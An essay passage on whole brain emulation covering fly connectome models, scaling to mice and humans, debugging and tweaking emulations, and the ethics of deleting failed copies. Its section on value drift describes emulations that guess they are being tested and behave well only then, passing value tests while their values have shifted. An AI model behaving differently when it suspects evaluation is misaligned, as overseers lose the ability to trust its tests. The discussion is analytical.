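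One reader of the post replied that people in a laboratory where he had worked considered networks easier to model than individual neurons. Those networks used very crude neurons. If crude neurons are good enough, his experience supports Hanson. If they aren't, the networks weren't adequate models of brains. The bet is also only that cells are easier to model than brains, and cells could still be too hard to model well enough.

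### A fly's brain with identical neurons

Fruit flies provide a more direct test. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published a model of a fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons connected as in a real fly. They used leaky integrate-and-fire, a very simple cell model. Excitatory signals raise a neuron's voltage, inhibitory signals lower it, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

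Suppose each signal raises the voltage by 3 units, the neuron fires at 7, and half of any rise leaks away every 10 milliseconds. Three signals at once add 9 units, so the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage peaks at 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and the neuron does not fire.

Shiu's team hardly adjusted the model. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every neuron the same threshold, leak and delays. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single number for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, according to Asimov Press. The model also predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of these predictions.

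So the same rule for every neuron, plus the wiring, was enough to get a good deal right. This makes Hanson's bet look better, although flies may be an easy case. Mineault notes that fly brains are much alike and that their function depends heavily on wiring, whereas more of the mammalian cortex's function depends on learning.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

To see whether a simulated brain produces realistic behaviour, modellers need to connect it to a body. This became easier when the Janelia Research Campus released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Another group mapped the brain and nerve cord of a female fly. Their work appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

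The male fly connectome set off a social media craze for virtual flies that played video games or traded cryptocurrency. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect made little real use of the connectome. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, for instance, had trained on one song and couldn't play others.

Some more serious projects had a similar problem. In 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company had combined the 2024 brain model with a published model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body with 87 joints. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, it connected these parts using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at whatever its designers reward. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga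 objected that with this kind of training, a random network might have made the body walk just as well. Shiu partly agreed, saying the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same objection with an experiment. They built a "digital sphinx" with the body of a fly and the brain of a *C. elegans* worm. They randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs.

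The sphinx walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network, which needed only sufficiently varied activity from the worm's brain. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is right if engineers have trained another component to produce that behaviour.

### Scrambling the wiring

One way to meet this objection is to leave out the training and check whether a scrambled brain does as well as the real one. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did both in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They turned the female fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 neurons and kept all the settings from the 2024 brain model. Two fixed rules connected the network to a body, one for the senses and one for the legs. They then placed simulated flies in nine arenas, which held 32 odour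 sources behind walls, and counted how many sources each fly reached.

| Condition | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring (each neuron keeps its number of connections) | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands from the real wiring replayed with the senses off | 2% |

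The measured wiring clearly matters here, but the behaviour also depends on what the researchers knew. Their rule for the legs steers using certain mushroom body outputs because biologists had already found that those neurons signal whether an odour is attractive. Some of the steering also works backwards. When the team activated a neuron that turns real flies left, the simulated left legs received more drive, which turns the simulated body right.

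Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and seven met every criterion the team had set in advance. For example, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it.

In one informative failure, an approaching object activated the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, but the signal stopped before it reached the jumping muscle. In a real fly, gap junctions carry much of this signal, but the connectome doesn't include them. When the researchers added a substitute by hand, the signal got through.

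In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the leg circuits of two male nerve cords, with about 10,000 neurons in each. They measured whether the circuits produced a rhythm and whether opposing muscles alternated. Their alternation score would be 1 if all 20 opposing pairs alternated perfectly and –1 if the muscles in every pair worked in unison.

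Rhythm was a poor test, since many scrambled circuits were more rhythmic than the real ones. Someone who judged the models by rhythm alone could have concluded that the wiring didn't matter. The real circuits did better at alternation, scoring 0.31 and 0.17, while the best scrambled versions scored 0.14 and 0.08. But even 0.31 is far below 1, so a model with the real wiring but identical neurons falls well short of real walking.

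### Mice and people

Neuroscientists have densely mapped only one cubic millimetre of the mouse brain, in the visual cortex. This is about 0.2% of the brain and contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Asimov Press describes a 50,000-neuron model of a column of mouse visual cortex. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the model leaves out more than 99.9% of them, and its builders have to invent the signals that would arrive from elsewhere. Larger simulations are possible, but their builders must guess most of the connections using statistical rules.

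Computing power isn't the main obstacle to emulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one current graphics processor could perform the calculations for a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and each processor has at most 288 gigabytes, so engineers would have to split the model across about four to seven processors.

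The map is harder to get. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, and that correcting the tracing alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press argues that expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels and better tracing software have since cut the project to about five years and $100 million. This is a forecast by an advocate of the technology, and nobody has yet produced a full mouse connectome.

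In 2024, a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The group estimated the wiring from one researcher's MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

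Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images needed to map a human brain would take up 2–2.8 zettabytes, 2,000–2,800 times as much as for a mouse. The Fudan simulation shows that computers can simulate a brain of roughly the right size. It can't show that the cell models are good enough, because the researchers had no real wiring map to run them on.

### Predicting activity without copying cells

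Stanford University is planning a different kind of digital human brain, an artificial intelligence model trained on recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers will record about 14,000 hours of activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes volunteers who watch, listen to, remember and describe natural scenes while scanners measure blood flow at millimetre resolution and magnetic fields at millisecond resolution. The project is scaling up an approach that has worked on part of a mouse's brain. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes a model of the mouse visual cortex that learned to predict how neurons respond to images.

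Neither project copies cells. One cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, so measuring its blood flow gives only a rough total of their activity. The Stanford team hypothesises that a model that matches both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will show activity in finer detail than the scanners can.

Zanichelli and colleagues would call a model like this a simulation, because it is meant to reproduce a brain's outputs but not necessarily their internal causes. An emulation has to reproduce both. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, while an emulation could actually remember the event or fail to.

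A predictive model is like the payroll program that programmers rewrote after watching the old one. It might be very useful, and its makers might not understand how it works, but it could miss anything the recordings didn't capture. Progress on such models is therefore progress towards the emulations in Hanson's scenario only where it produces data that helps to test them. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review with a related conclusion, that measuring a particular person's brain well enough is a bigger obstacle than computing.

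### Diagnosing a faulty emulation

Suppose engineers finish an emulation of a woman's brain. It speaks in her voice and recalls her wedding, but it panics every few minutes. The engineers have no theory of how a brain produces panic. Hanson can defend step 3 only if they can fix the fault anyway.

They could start by checking each type of cell model against living neurons in a dish, much as an emulator writer checks instructions against the original machine. This should catch large errors, but small ones can still cause trouble if many cells share them. In a group of neurons that excite one another, for example, each unit of activity might produce another 0.9 units in the next round. One unit of steady input then builds up to 1 ÷ (1 – 0.9) = 10 units of activity. If every cell model responds 5% too strongly, 0.9 becomes 0.945 and the activity rises to about 18 units. An error of 10% gives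 100 units, and with an error of 12% the activity grows without limit. Real neurons have mechanisms that limit their activity, and the models would have to reproduce those accurately too.

Minnick and colleagues found a similar fault. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In their network, it activated 68%, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. They could see that something was wrong without a theory of smell, because other scientists had measured the normal figure.

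Finding the cause was harder, because the activity came from a feedback loop involving 11 types of excitatory neuron. When the team silenced these one at a time, one type reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%, and the other ten made almost no difference. Adding up the separate effects suggested that silencing all 11 together would leave 40% of the Kenyon cells active, but it left 3%. The team brought the figure into the normal range by reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, but this doesn't prove that those synapses are weaker in a real fly. They also noticed that the software had misclassified a neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells as one that excites them. They could tell because biologists had already identified the chemical it releases.

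Engineers could find some faults with even less knowledge. If they had a slower but more accurate model of every cell type, they could swap in those models for half of the types and see whether the panic stopped. If it did, the fault would lie in that half, and they could divide it again. With 1,000 types, ten rounds would find a single bad model, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The method fails when there is no accurate model to swap in, and it is much slower when several faults combine, as they did in the fly.

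None of these methods requires knowing how brains think, but they do require a good deal of information about what normal activity looks like in each part of the brain, which is more than step 3 seems to require. Scientists have much of this information for flies. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of single neurons will cover only a small part of the brain for the foreseeable future. Because today's scanning methods destroy the brain, engineers would have to make any recordings of the volunteer's brain activity before the scan.

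Where developers lack recordings, they would have to rely on behaviour. Linssen and Koene propose tests for this. Some compare the network's activity with a real brain's, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others come from psychology, such as recalling the letter shown two steps earlier in a sequence, sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, or retrieving personal memories. The aim is to match the original person rather than to score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

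Such tests would expose many failures, and they are much more demanding than checking whether a simulated fly walks. Linssen and Koene think even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. Researchers haven't agreed on which tests to include or what scores would be good enough. Becoming an emulation might change someone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing right after the upload, before those changes make the comparison harder to interpret. Engineers could learn from the tests that the volunteer's emulation panics too much, but not which of its billions of neurons are responsible.

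### Whether it could learn

An emulation could pass every test on its first day and still be unable to learn. Brains store lasting memories partly by switching genes on and off, making new proteins, and growing or removing synapses. Linssen and Koene list many molecular processes that affect how synapses change, including chemical modifications to proteins and signals that travel backwards across the synapse. Electron microscopes show hardly any of these processes. An emulation that left them out might be like a person with severe amnesia, who can talk about the past but can't remember this morning, and so be of limited use to an employer.

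Hanson's approach could partly account for learning. Learning is also something cells do, so a cell model could include a rule for how activity changes a synapse without representing each molecule involved. Minnick and colleagues added such a rule to their simulated fly, so that when dopamine is present, active Kenyon cells lose some of their influence on the neurons they signal. After training, the fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached.

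The experiment also showed how a network that seems to work can still learn incorrectly. Before the team corrected the overactive Kenyon cells, different odours activated nearly the same cells, so training on one odour weakened the response to another about as much as the response to the trained odour. After the correction, training weakened mainly the response to the trained odour.

A rule may not be enough if synapses differ in ways visible only in their molecules. Two synapses might have the same size and strength today, while one has just begun to store a memory and the other hasn't. Scientists could learn the general rule from experiments on other brains, but they would have to get the state of each synapse from the scan. Nobody knows how much of that state an emulation could do without. Losing a few hours of unfinished memories, as people sometimes do after a concussion, would be tolerable,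 but the emulation would need whatever keeps old memories stable for decades.

Testing for slow failures of this kind takes a long time. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, an emulation would need 120 years to live through one subjective year. At 1,000 times human speed, it would need less than nine hours. Engineers could test long-term learning thoroughly only once emulations ran fast. Until then, they would have to sell or employ emulations without knowing how well they would last.

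## What can be changed in an emulation nobody understands

Suppose the engineers cure the emulated woman's panic and she turns out to be an excellent accountant. Her employer could have a thousand copies of her at work the same afternoon. But if the employer wanted one emulation with both her accounting skill and a colleague's fluent Japanese, the engineers wouldn't know how to start, even though their computers hold both skills.

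In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) treated each emulation as a "big opaque black box" that people either use whole or don't use. In the early era he described, nobody can assemble a mind from parts of several others, merge two copies that have diverged, or run only the part of a mind that makes music.

The table sorts the things people might want to do with an emulation by what they would need to know about brains beyond the cell models they already have.

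| Operation | Further knowledge of the brain it requires |
|---|---|
| Copy, pause, save or restore | None |
| Run faster or slower | None |
| Choose whom to scan | None, only evidence of what each person can do |
| Teach | None beyond what human teachers know |
| Tweak | Which settings exist, and how to measure the result of changing them |
| Run one faculty alone | Which cells the faculty uses, and what signals the rest of the brain sends them |
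| Transplant a skill | How one brain stores the skill, and how another could use it |
| Merge two diverged copies | What the changes in each copy do, and how they would interact |

### Using an emulation whole

A stored emulation is a very long list of numbers, and copying the list copies everything in it. Saving and restoring an emulation work the same way. Hanson expects that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes.

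Changing speed is nearly as simple. Many processors share the work of running an emulation, so its owner can speed it up by renting more of them. Hanson expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to at least a million times human speed. All the emulated cells speed up together, so their relative timing stays the same. The outside world does not speed up, so an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a person's one-second delay in replying as nearly 17 minutes. It would therefore need company and surroundings that run at its own speed.

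Owners could do a lot by combining these operations. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation regularly, finding the saved state that works best, and starting a fresh copy from it for every short task. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, though it would require deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies. Owners wouldn't need to understand why the emulation worked so well in that state. An emulation that is awake for 16 hours a day and saves itself every five minutes would give them about 70,000 states a year to choose from.

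Shulman proposes something similar for education. Teachers could give different lessons to thousands or millions of copies, test them, and start the next round from the best performers. The emulated brain would rewire itself, as a student's brain does now, provided the engineers had got its learning rules right.

### Why merging is harder than copying

If two copies of the accountant spent a year apart, one learning Japanese and the other tax law, engineers could list every difference between them, because both began with the same synapses. The obvious way to merge them would be to apply both sets of changes to the original.

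The earlier circuit, whose two settings must multiply to 16, shows how merging can fail. Suppose both settings start at 4. Learning moves them to 2 and 8 in one copy and to 8 and 2 in the other, so both circuits still work. Applying both sets of changes to the original gives 4 − 2 + 4 = 6 for each setting, and 6 × 6 = 36, so the merged circuit fails. If learning Japanese and learning tax law had changed separate circuits, the merger might succeed, which is another reason it matters how modular brains are. Copies apart for ten minutes should also be easier to merge than copies apart for a year, because fewer of their synapses would differ.

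Moving a skill between two people is harder still, because their brains never had the same synapses. Different lobsters produce the same stomach rhythm with quite different neural settings, and two people may well store the same Japanese verb in quite different ways. Someone who wanted to run a musical faculty on its own would also have to supply all the signals it normally receives from the rest of the brain.

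Hanson suggests that two emulations could read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. This should be easiest for recent copies of one person, whose brain areas match almost cell for cell. It would convey passing thoughts, but not skills learned over a year of study.

### Blind search

Engineers could look for useful tweaks without any theory of how the brain works. Suppose an emulation has 1,000 adjustable settings, such as how strongly one type of cell responds to dopamine. A blind search would go like this:

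1. Start two copies from the same saved state.
2. Change one setting in one of the copies, say by 5%.
3. Give both copies the same tests.
4. Keep the change if the altered copy does better, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat from the best version so far.

Testing a change on an emulation is a much cleaner experiment than a drug trial, because it compares a person with herself in an identical state of mind. Shulman says changes to the software could mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation mentally ill or less able.

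Some changes would appear to help only by luck. If none of the 1,000 changes made any difference, about 23 altered copies would still score more than two standard deviations above the original by chance. Testing those 23 again would rule out nearly all of them.

Interactions are a bigger problem, because testing one change at a time would miss pairs of changes that help only in combination. With 1,000 settings, engineers would have to test 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). If each test lasts a subjective month and the engineers have 1,000 machines, each running one emulation at 1,000 times human speed, testing every pair would take about 15 days. Testing every group of three would take nearly 14 years, and every group of four about 3,450 years. Those figures cover only one size and direction of change for each setting.

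Engineers could instead make many versions of an emulation, each with many settings altered at random, and pick the best. If the versions' abilities follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 should be about 3.2 standard deviations above their average, and the best of a million about 4.9. As with embryo selection, the best candidate's lead over the average grows slowly with the number of candidates.

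These figures assume that the test measures ability perfectly. The top candidate's score usually comes partly from luck or a knack for that particular test. If the correlation between the test and real ability is only 0.5, the expected gains halve, to about 1.6 and 2.4 standard deviations.

Engineers can reduce the error due to luck by testing again. If luck alone explains why the correlation is only 0.5, averaging nine tests raises it to about 0.87. They could restore the same saved state before each test so that the candidate gains nothing from practice, but they would need new questions, because an identical state given identical questions might well produce identical answers. Repetition doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing, such as knowledge of accounting rules when the job requires noticing that a client is lying.

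The chosen candidate's lead is over the average candidate, and most random changes do harm. Suppose the changes lower ability by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With a perfect test, the best of 1,000 candidates would be about 6 points better than the original. If test scores had a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the chosen candidate would be about 2 points worse than the original on average, and the engineers would need a million candidates to expect a 2-point improvement.

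### Choosing people instead of altering them

The same arithmetic applies to an employer choosing among existing people, but the average candidate is much better because every candidate already has a working mind. An employer misled by the test gets someone ordinary, whereas engineers who misjudge an altered emulation may get someone deranged.

Existing people also come with decades of evidence about how well their minds work. A month of testing might miss a fault that causes a breakdown after ten years, but a 50-year-old's friends and colleagues would probably have noticed it. There are also many people to choose from, since about 8,000 of the world's eight billion are one in a million at any given ability. Hanson expects that most emulations will be copies of a small number of people, roughly as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

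A person who thrives in an office might hate being one of ten thousand copies, so a good record in human life would not be quite enough evidence for an employer. Employers would have to test for that too, but testing how a sound mind copes with odd circumstances is much less risky than testing a mind that nobody has ever had.

Selection can't exceed the best that already exists, so people would still be tempted to alter minds to go further. Hanson's own assumptions leave some room for this. If each of the thousand useful tweaks in his analysis of wages raised an ability by only 0.02 standard deviations and the effects added up, an emulation with all of them would be 20 standard deviations above the original, far beyond the human range in which he expects emulations to stay. This wouldn't happen if most tweaks were alternatives to one another, suited different jobs, or interfered when combined.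 Those conditions are plausible, but they don't follow just from the fact that nobody understands the brain.

### Searching for intelligence and changing values

Blind search might go much further than Hanson expects. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how brains work. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says the brain looks like "spaghetti code", but that if evolution can try variations, people can too. Brains also tolerate a lot of disruption. Some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove the cortex from one side of the brain.

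Search on emulations could be very quick. If each generation needs one subjective year of testing, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could complete 1,000 generations in a calendar year. At that rate, the hundred generations of the maize-breeding experiment would take about five weeks.

The comparison with maize is imperfect, because breeders could combine good genes from different plants by crossing them. Engineers can't cross two people's emulated brains. If all the candidates were variants of one emulation, engineers could combine settings from different successful variants, but they couldn't combine what the variants had learned. The brain's tolerance of damage suggests that many changes do little harm, which makes a search less hazardous, but it isn't evidence that many changes would be improvements. Nobody can say how far a search would get until there are emulations to try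 it on.

If engineers did manage to improve emulations by keeping the changes that raise test scores, the emulations' values would probably drift. A test of reasoning doesn't measure kindness, so a change that improves reasoning and reduces kindness would pass. Suppose each change they keep also shifts kindness by 0.1 standard deviations in a random direction. The shifts partly cancel out, so the typical total is 0.1 × √100 = 1 standard deviation after 100 changes, and 10 after 10,000. If the shifts all reduce kindness, because ruthless emulations do slightly better on the tests, 100 changes are enough to reduce it by 10 standard deviations. Salamon warns that once people start editing emulations, "the brains can become inhuman fast."

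The engineers could test values as well as ability. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. But a search keeps whatever passes the tests, including emulations that have guessed they are being tested and behave accordingly. The search also makes them better at guessing. Observing the emulated brain directly would help only if somebody knew what disloyalty looks like in a brain, and people in this era lack that kind of knowledge.

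Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An emulation with a tempting chance to steal would then suspect a test and behave well. This could make an untrustworthy emulation safe to employ as long as it remained unsure, but it wouldn't restore the values the search had changed.

A cautious developer could give each improved generation plenty of subjective time to work out how to limit the drift before starting the next. Or the developer could stop once the emulations were slightly more able than people, and set them to work on understanding the brain properly. Emulations start with human values, so ending the search early might leave most of those values intact. Both plans depend on restraint from everyone else who could run such a search, and Shulman expects competition to discourage it. When a small advantage in productivity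 decides who can afford hardware, developers may have to adopt changes that raise output even if they also raise the risk of insanity or altered values.

Values can also change through ordinary experience. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. This requires no understanding of how a brain holds values, because it prevents any lasting change, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to produce a different mind.

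### The versions that fail

Shulman calls the ability to delete failed experiments and reuse their computing power "essential". If emulations have experiences, some of those failures could be people in distress. Suppose engineers test all 499,500 pairs of changes for a subjective month each, and one pair in ten causes serious distress. The search would produce about 4,160 subjective years of serious distress. Stopping each bad trial after an hour would cut this to less than six years, but an hour is too short to reveal the slow faults that engineers most need to find.

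In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company developing an emulation called Emma by trial and error in 2080. The company starts by averaging settings from thousands of scanned brains. The result is incoherent, as one might expect from the lobster circuits, where the average of several working settings may not work. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thinking resembles a dream or a psychosis, and about another million before she thinks coherently. The company then tests her values by deceiving her about her situation. When she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again.

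Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her. It creates her to be useful, knowing how much harm the process will do. It destroys many versions of her, each of whom may be a distinct person. It makes her suffer, mostly for other people's benefit. The company might call the deletions self-defence, since an emulation with bad values could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that the early, confused versions threatened nobody, and that the company itself created the later danger. They think the company's most promising defence is that deletion was kinder than letting a suffering version continue, but a company that says this admits causing the suffering.

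Emma's story is not meant as a prediction. Each of Hanson's emulations would start from one working brain, so their makers might skip most of the incoherent stage. But the makers would still have to correct faulty early versions, and anyone who then searched for tweaks would create new failures on purpose. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the key ethical issues in developing a working one.

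Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that when researchers can't tell whether a virtual animal suffers, they should judge its treatment by analogy with real animals. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recommends a "better safe than sorry" approach, assuming that an emulated mouse may feel what a mouse feels. Researchers could then give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems. These measures are less practical in a search for tweaks to human minds, because an emulation without pain or distress is no longer the mind that the engineers want to improve.

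Sandberg also points out that a flawed scan could produce a brain-damaged emulation that the researchers would have a duty to look after. They might have no right to switch it off, and he is unsure whether they could store it while they tried to make a better version. A research group could therefore have another emulation to look after each time it failed, which would make it impossible to search through hundreds of thousands of variants.

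Consent might solve part of the problem. Some people would accept the deletion of a short-lived copy if another copy carried on, and Shulman notes they might see it as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before. Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths". But he leaves open whether having a backup makes it acceptable for an emulation to volunteer for very painful or lethal experiments, though he says current views on self-experimentation rule this out.

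Consent is particularly doubtful for blind search, because the volunteer agrees beforehand but the altered copy lives through the result. The copy might want to withdraw, or the alteration might have left it unable to decide. It would also depend completely on whoever controlled its hardware. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that this vulnerability has had less attention than other ethical questions about emulations. A reasonable minimum would be to let every altered copy stop its own trial, though this would protect only copies that are still well enough to ask.

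### Why old emulations would be replaced

Experience will change an emulation even if nobody alters it. Hanson expects emulated minds to grow less flexible as they adapt to particular kinds of work, until within a few subjective centuries they can't compete with younger ones and have to retire. On The Jim Rutt Show, he put retirement at roughly one subjective century for a typical emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, which is a little more than five calendar weeks.

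His reason is a general hypothesis, which he defends in *Why Does Software Rot?*, that systems that adapt to one context tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. He distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which isn't. The more content a system has fitted to its architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. An accountant with 80 years' experience might have thousands of habits that all rely on one way of classifying expenses. If a new tax law required a different classification, she would have to unlearn most of them, far more than a new graduate would.

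Hanson's readers disputed whether this explains mental ageing in people. In the comment thread *Can you think of exceptions?*, one of them argued that biological decay is enough to explain it. Neurons die, plaques build up in the brain, and muscle and liver cells also decline with age even though their tasks never change. Engineers could spare emulations this decay by leaving cell ageing out of their cell models. If the commenter is right, emulations might stay flexible far longer than Hanson thinks.

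Another contributor to the thread cited the old observation that outdated scientific theories disappear only when their supporters die, which looks more like accumulated habit than decay. But older scientists also learn new material less easily for biological reasons, and they have more to lose if their field changes. Evidence from human lives can hardly show whether habit or decay is responsible, because people accumulate experience and biological damage at the same time. An emulation without cell ageing would separate the two. Until someone can run one for a subjective century, Hanson's figure is a guess. Emma's performance also falls sharply after about a hundred subjective years, but Bradley and Saad took that detail from Hanson, so it isn't independent evidence for his figure.

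If Hanson is right, owners would replace old emulations because they couldn't repair them. To repair one, they would have to find the synapses that hold its outdated habits, among trillions of others, and make them easier to change without damaging the skills that depend on them. A crude tweak could make all the synapses easier to change, but the emulation might then forget old things as fast as it learned new ones.

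Restoring a younger copy from the archive does not require understanding how the emulation works. The employer could take the accountant as she was at 30 and train her in the new tax law. Ten subjective years of training would take less than four days at 1,000 times human speed, and the employer could then copy the trained version as often as needed. The younger copy would not know anything her older self had learned since age 30, and her older self could pass it on only by teaching her.

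The older emulation needn't be deleted. Hanson suggested in 2012 that emulations could retire by running at a thousandth of their working speed, which would cost about a thousandth as much and make the world seem to change a thousand times faster. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, emulations that couldn't support themselves or pay for retirement would be erased.

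## How long emulations would stay poorly understood

An employer who had to retire every emulated accountant after a subjective century would pay well for a way to repair them instead. Researchers would therefore have good reasons to study emulated brains, which would be much easier to study than living ones. If they reached a deep understanding within a few weeks, the early emulation era would be very short.

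Rafal Smigrodzki expected researchers to make quick progress with emulations. He knew how slow neuroscience can be, having spent several years on a failed search for genes that wire part of the brain, but in his June 2016 exchange with Hanson he argued that emulations would be different. Brains are modular, he said, and they organise themselves from a small number of principles, filling in the details by learning. Researchers would also be able to read the state of every cell and draw on whole scientific disciplines to interpret it. He thought an emulation could keep its most important memories and attitudes while clearing out the clutter that makes old minds inflexible.

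He was answering Hanson's comparison of brains to old financial software whose source code is lost. Hanson argued that even someone with dozens of these programs, all doing similar jobs, would struggle to extract a generic financial system from the machine instructions alone. When Smigrodzki objected that such programs don't organise themselves as brains do, Hanson told him to imagine old statistical programs, which learn from data. Hanson also said that nobody knows whether all parts of the brain use the same "language", and that programmers who try to make old software young again have only limited success.

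### What a small genome implies

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the genome fits into about 775 megabytes. Identifying one neuron out of 85 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of each of the 85 trillion connections in the brain would take around 380 terabytes, roughly half a million times the size of the genome.

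The genome therefore can't specify each connection in a brain, and must rely on general rules for growth and learning. In an earlier thread, *sciam blog article* (2016), Smigrodzki compared the brain to AlphaGo, a program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. He expected a description of AlphaGo's underlying algorithm to be many times shorter than one of the program after it had played millions of games. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* makes a similar case, citing the success of simple artificial networks that learn from data.

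But short rules can still be hard to work out. Hanson had pointed out that even 100 megabytes of code can be very complex. At 40 characters a line, it would come to 2.5 million lines, with no comments to explain them. Much shorter programs can also be hard to understand. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives the busy beaver problem as an example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. The problem asks how much the simplest programs of a given size can do before they stop. Mathematicians took decades to solve it for programs with only five internal states, and finished in 2024.

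The size of the genome also limits only what a person inherits. An adult's emulation contains decades of learning as well, which engineers would have to edit to give an accountant fluent Japanese. Smigrodzki agreed that most of the complexity of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, comes from learning. This makes it more plausible that someone could build a new mind from a few principles, but it doesn't make an existing mind easier to alter.

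Smigrodzki also guessed that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence might take as little as 9 kilobytes of genetic code. Even if he is right, that is only the size of the change. A programmer can transform what a long program does by altering one line, but the rest of the program remains just as complex. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a clearly different architecture. A small genetic change is equally consistent with his view and Smigrodzki's. Hanson did say that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

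### Whether the brain divides into modules

Smigrodzki cited brain-machine interfaces as evidence that brains are modular. In these, a few hundred electrodes record from the brain, and software turns the signals into movements of a limb. The interface bypasses the cerebellum and the spinal cord, so he concluded that people can already divide the brain into useful parts. Hanson replied that one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software. His reply seems right, because the interface works where the brain is sending out commands, and the user can learn to adapt to it. Engineers would find it much harder to replace a part in the middle of the brain's processing.

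Neuroscientists know less about how the brain's inner systems work together. In Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, the neuroscientist Anna Ivanova says it "is still an open question" how information gets from the language system to the reasoning systems. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* suggests that each region probably has its own fine wiring. If so, understanding one region would help less in understanding the next.

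Smigrodzki's position was more qualified than the June exchange suggests. In March he had described the midbrain and the structures below it as non-modular and "spaghetti-like", with details fixed by the genes. He claimed modularity only for the cortex and parts of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Hanson answered in *How Good 99% Brains?* (2016) that the size of a brain part is a poor guide to how much design it contains, just as a few lines of code can use most of a computer's memory. Someone who understood the easiest quarter of the brain's volume might understand only 1% of its "code". Even someone who understood 99% of the volume could be very far from building something as useful as a whole brain.

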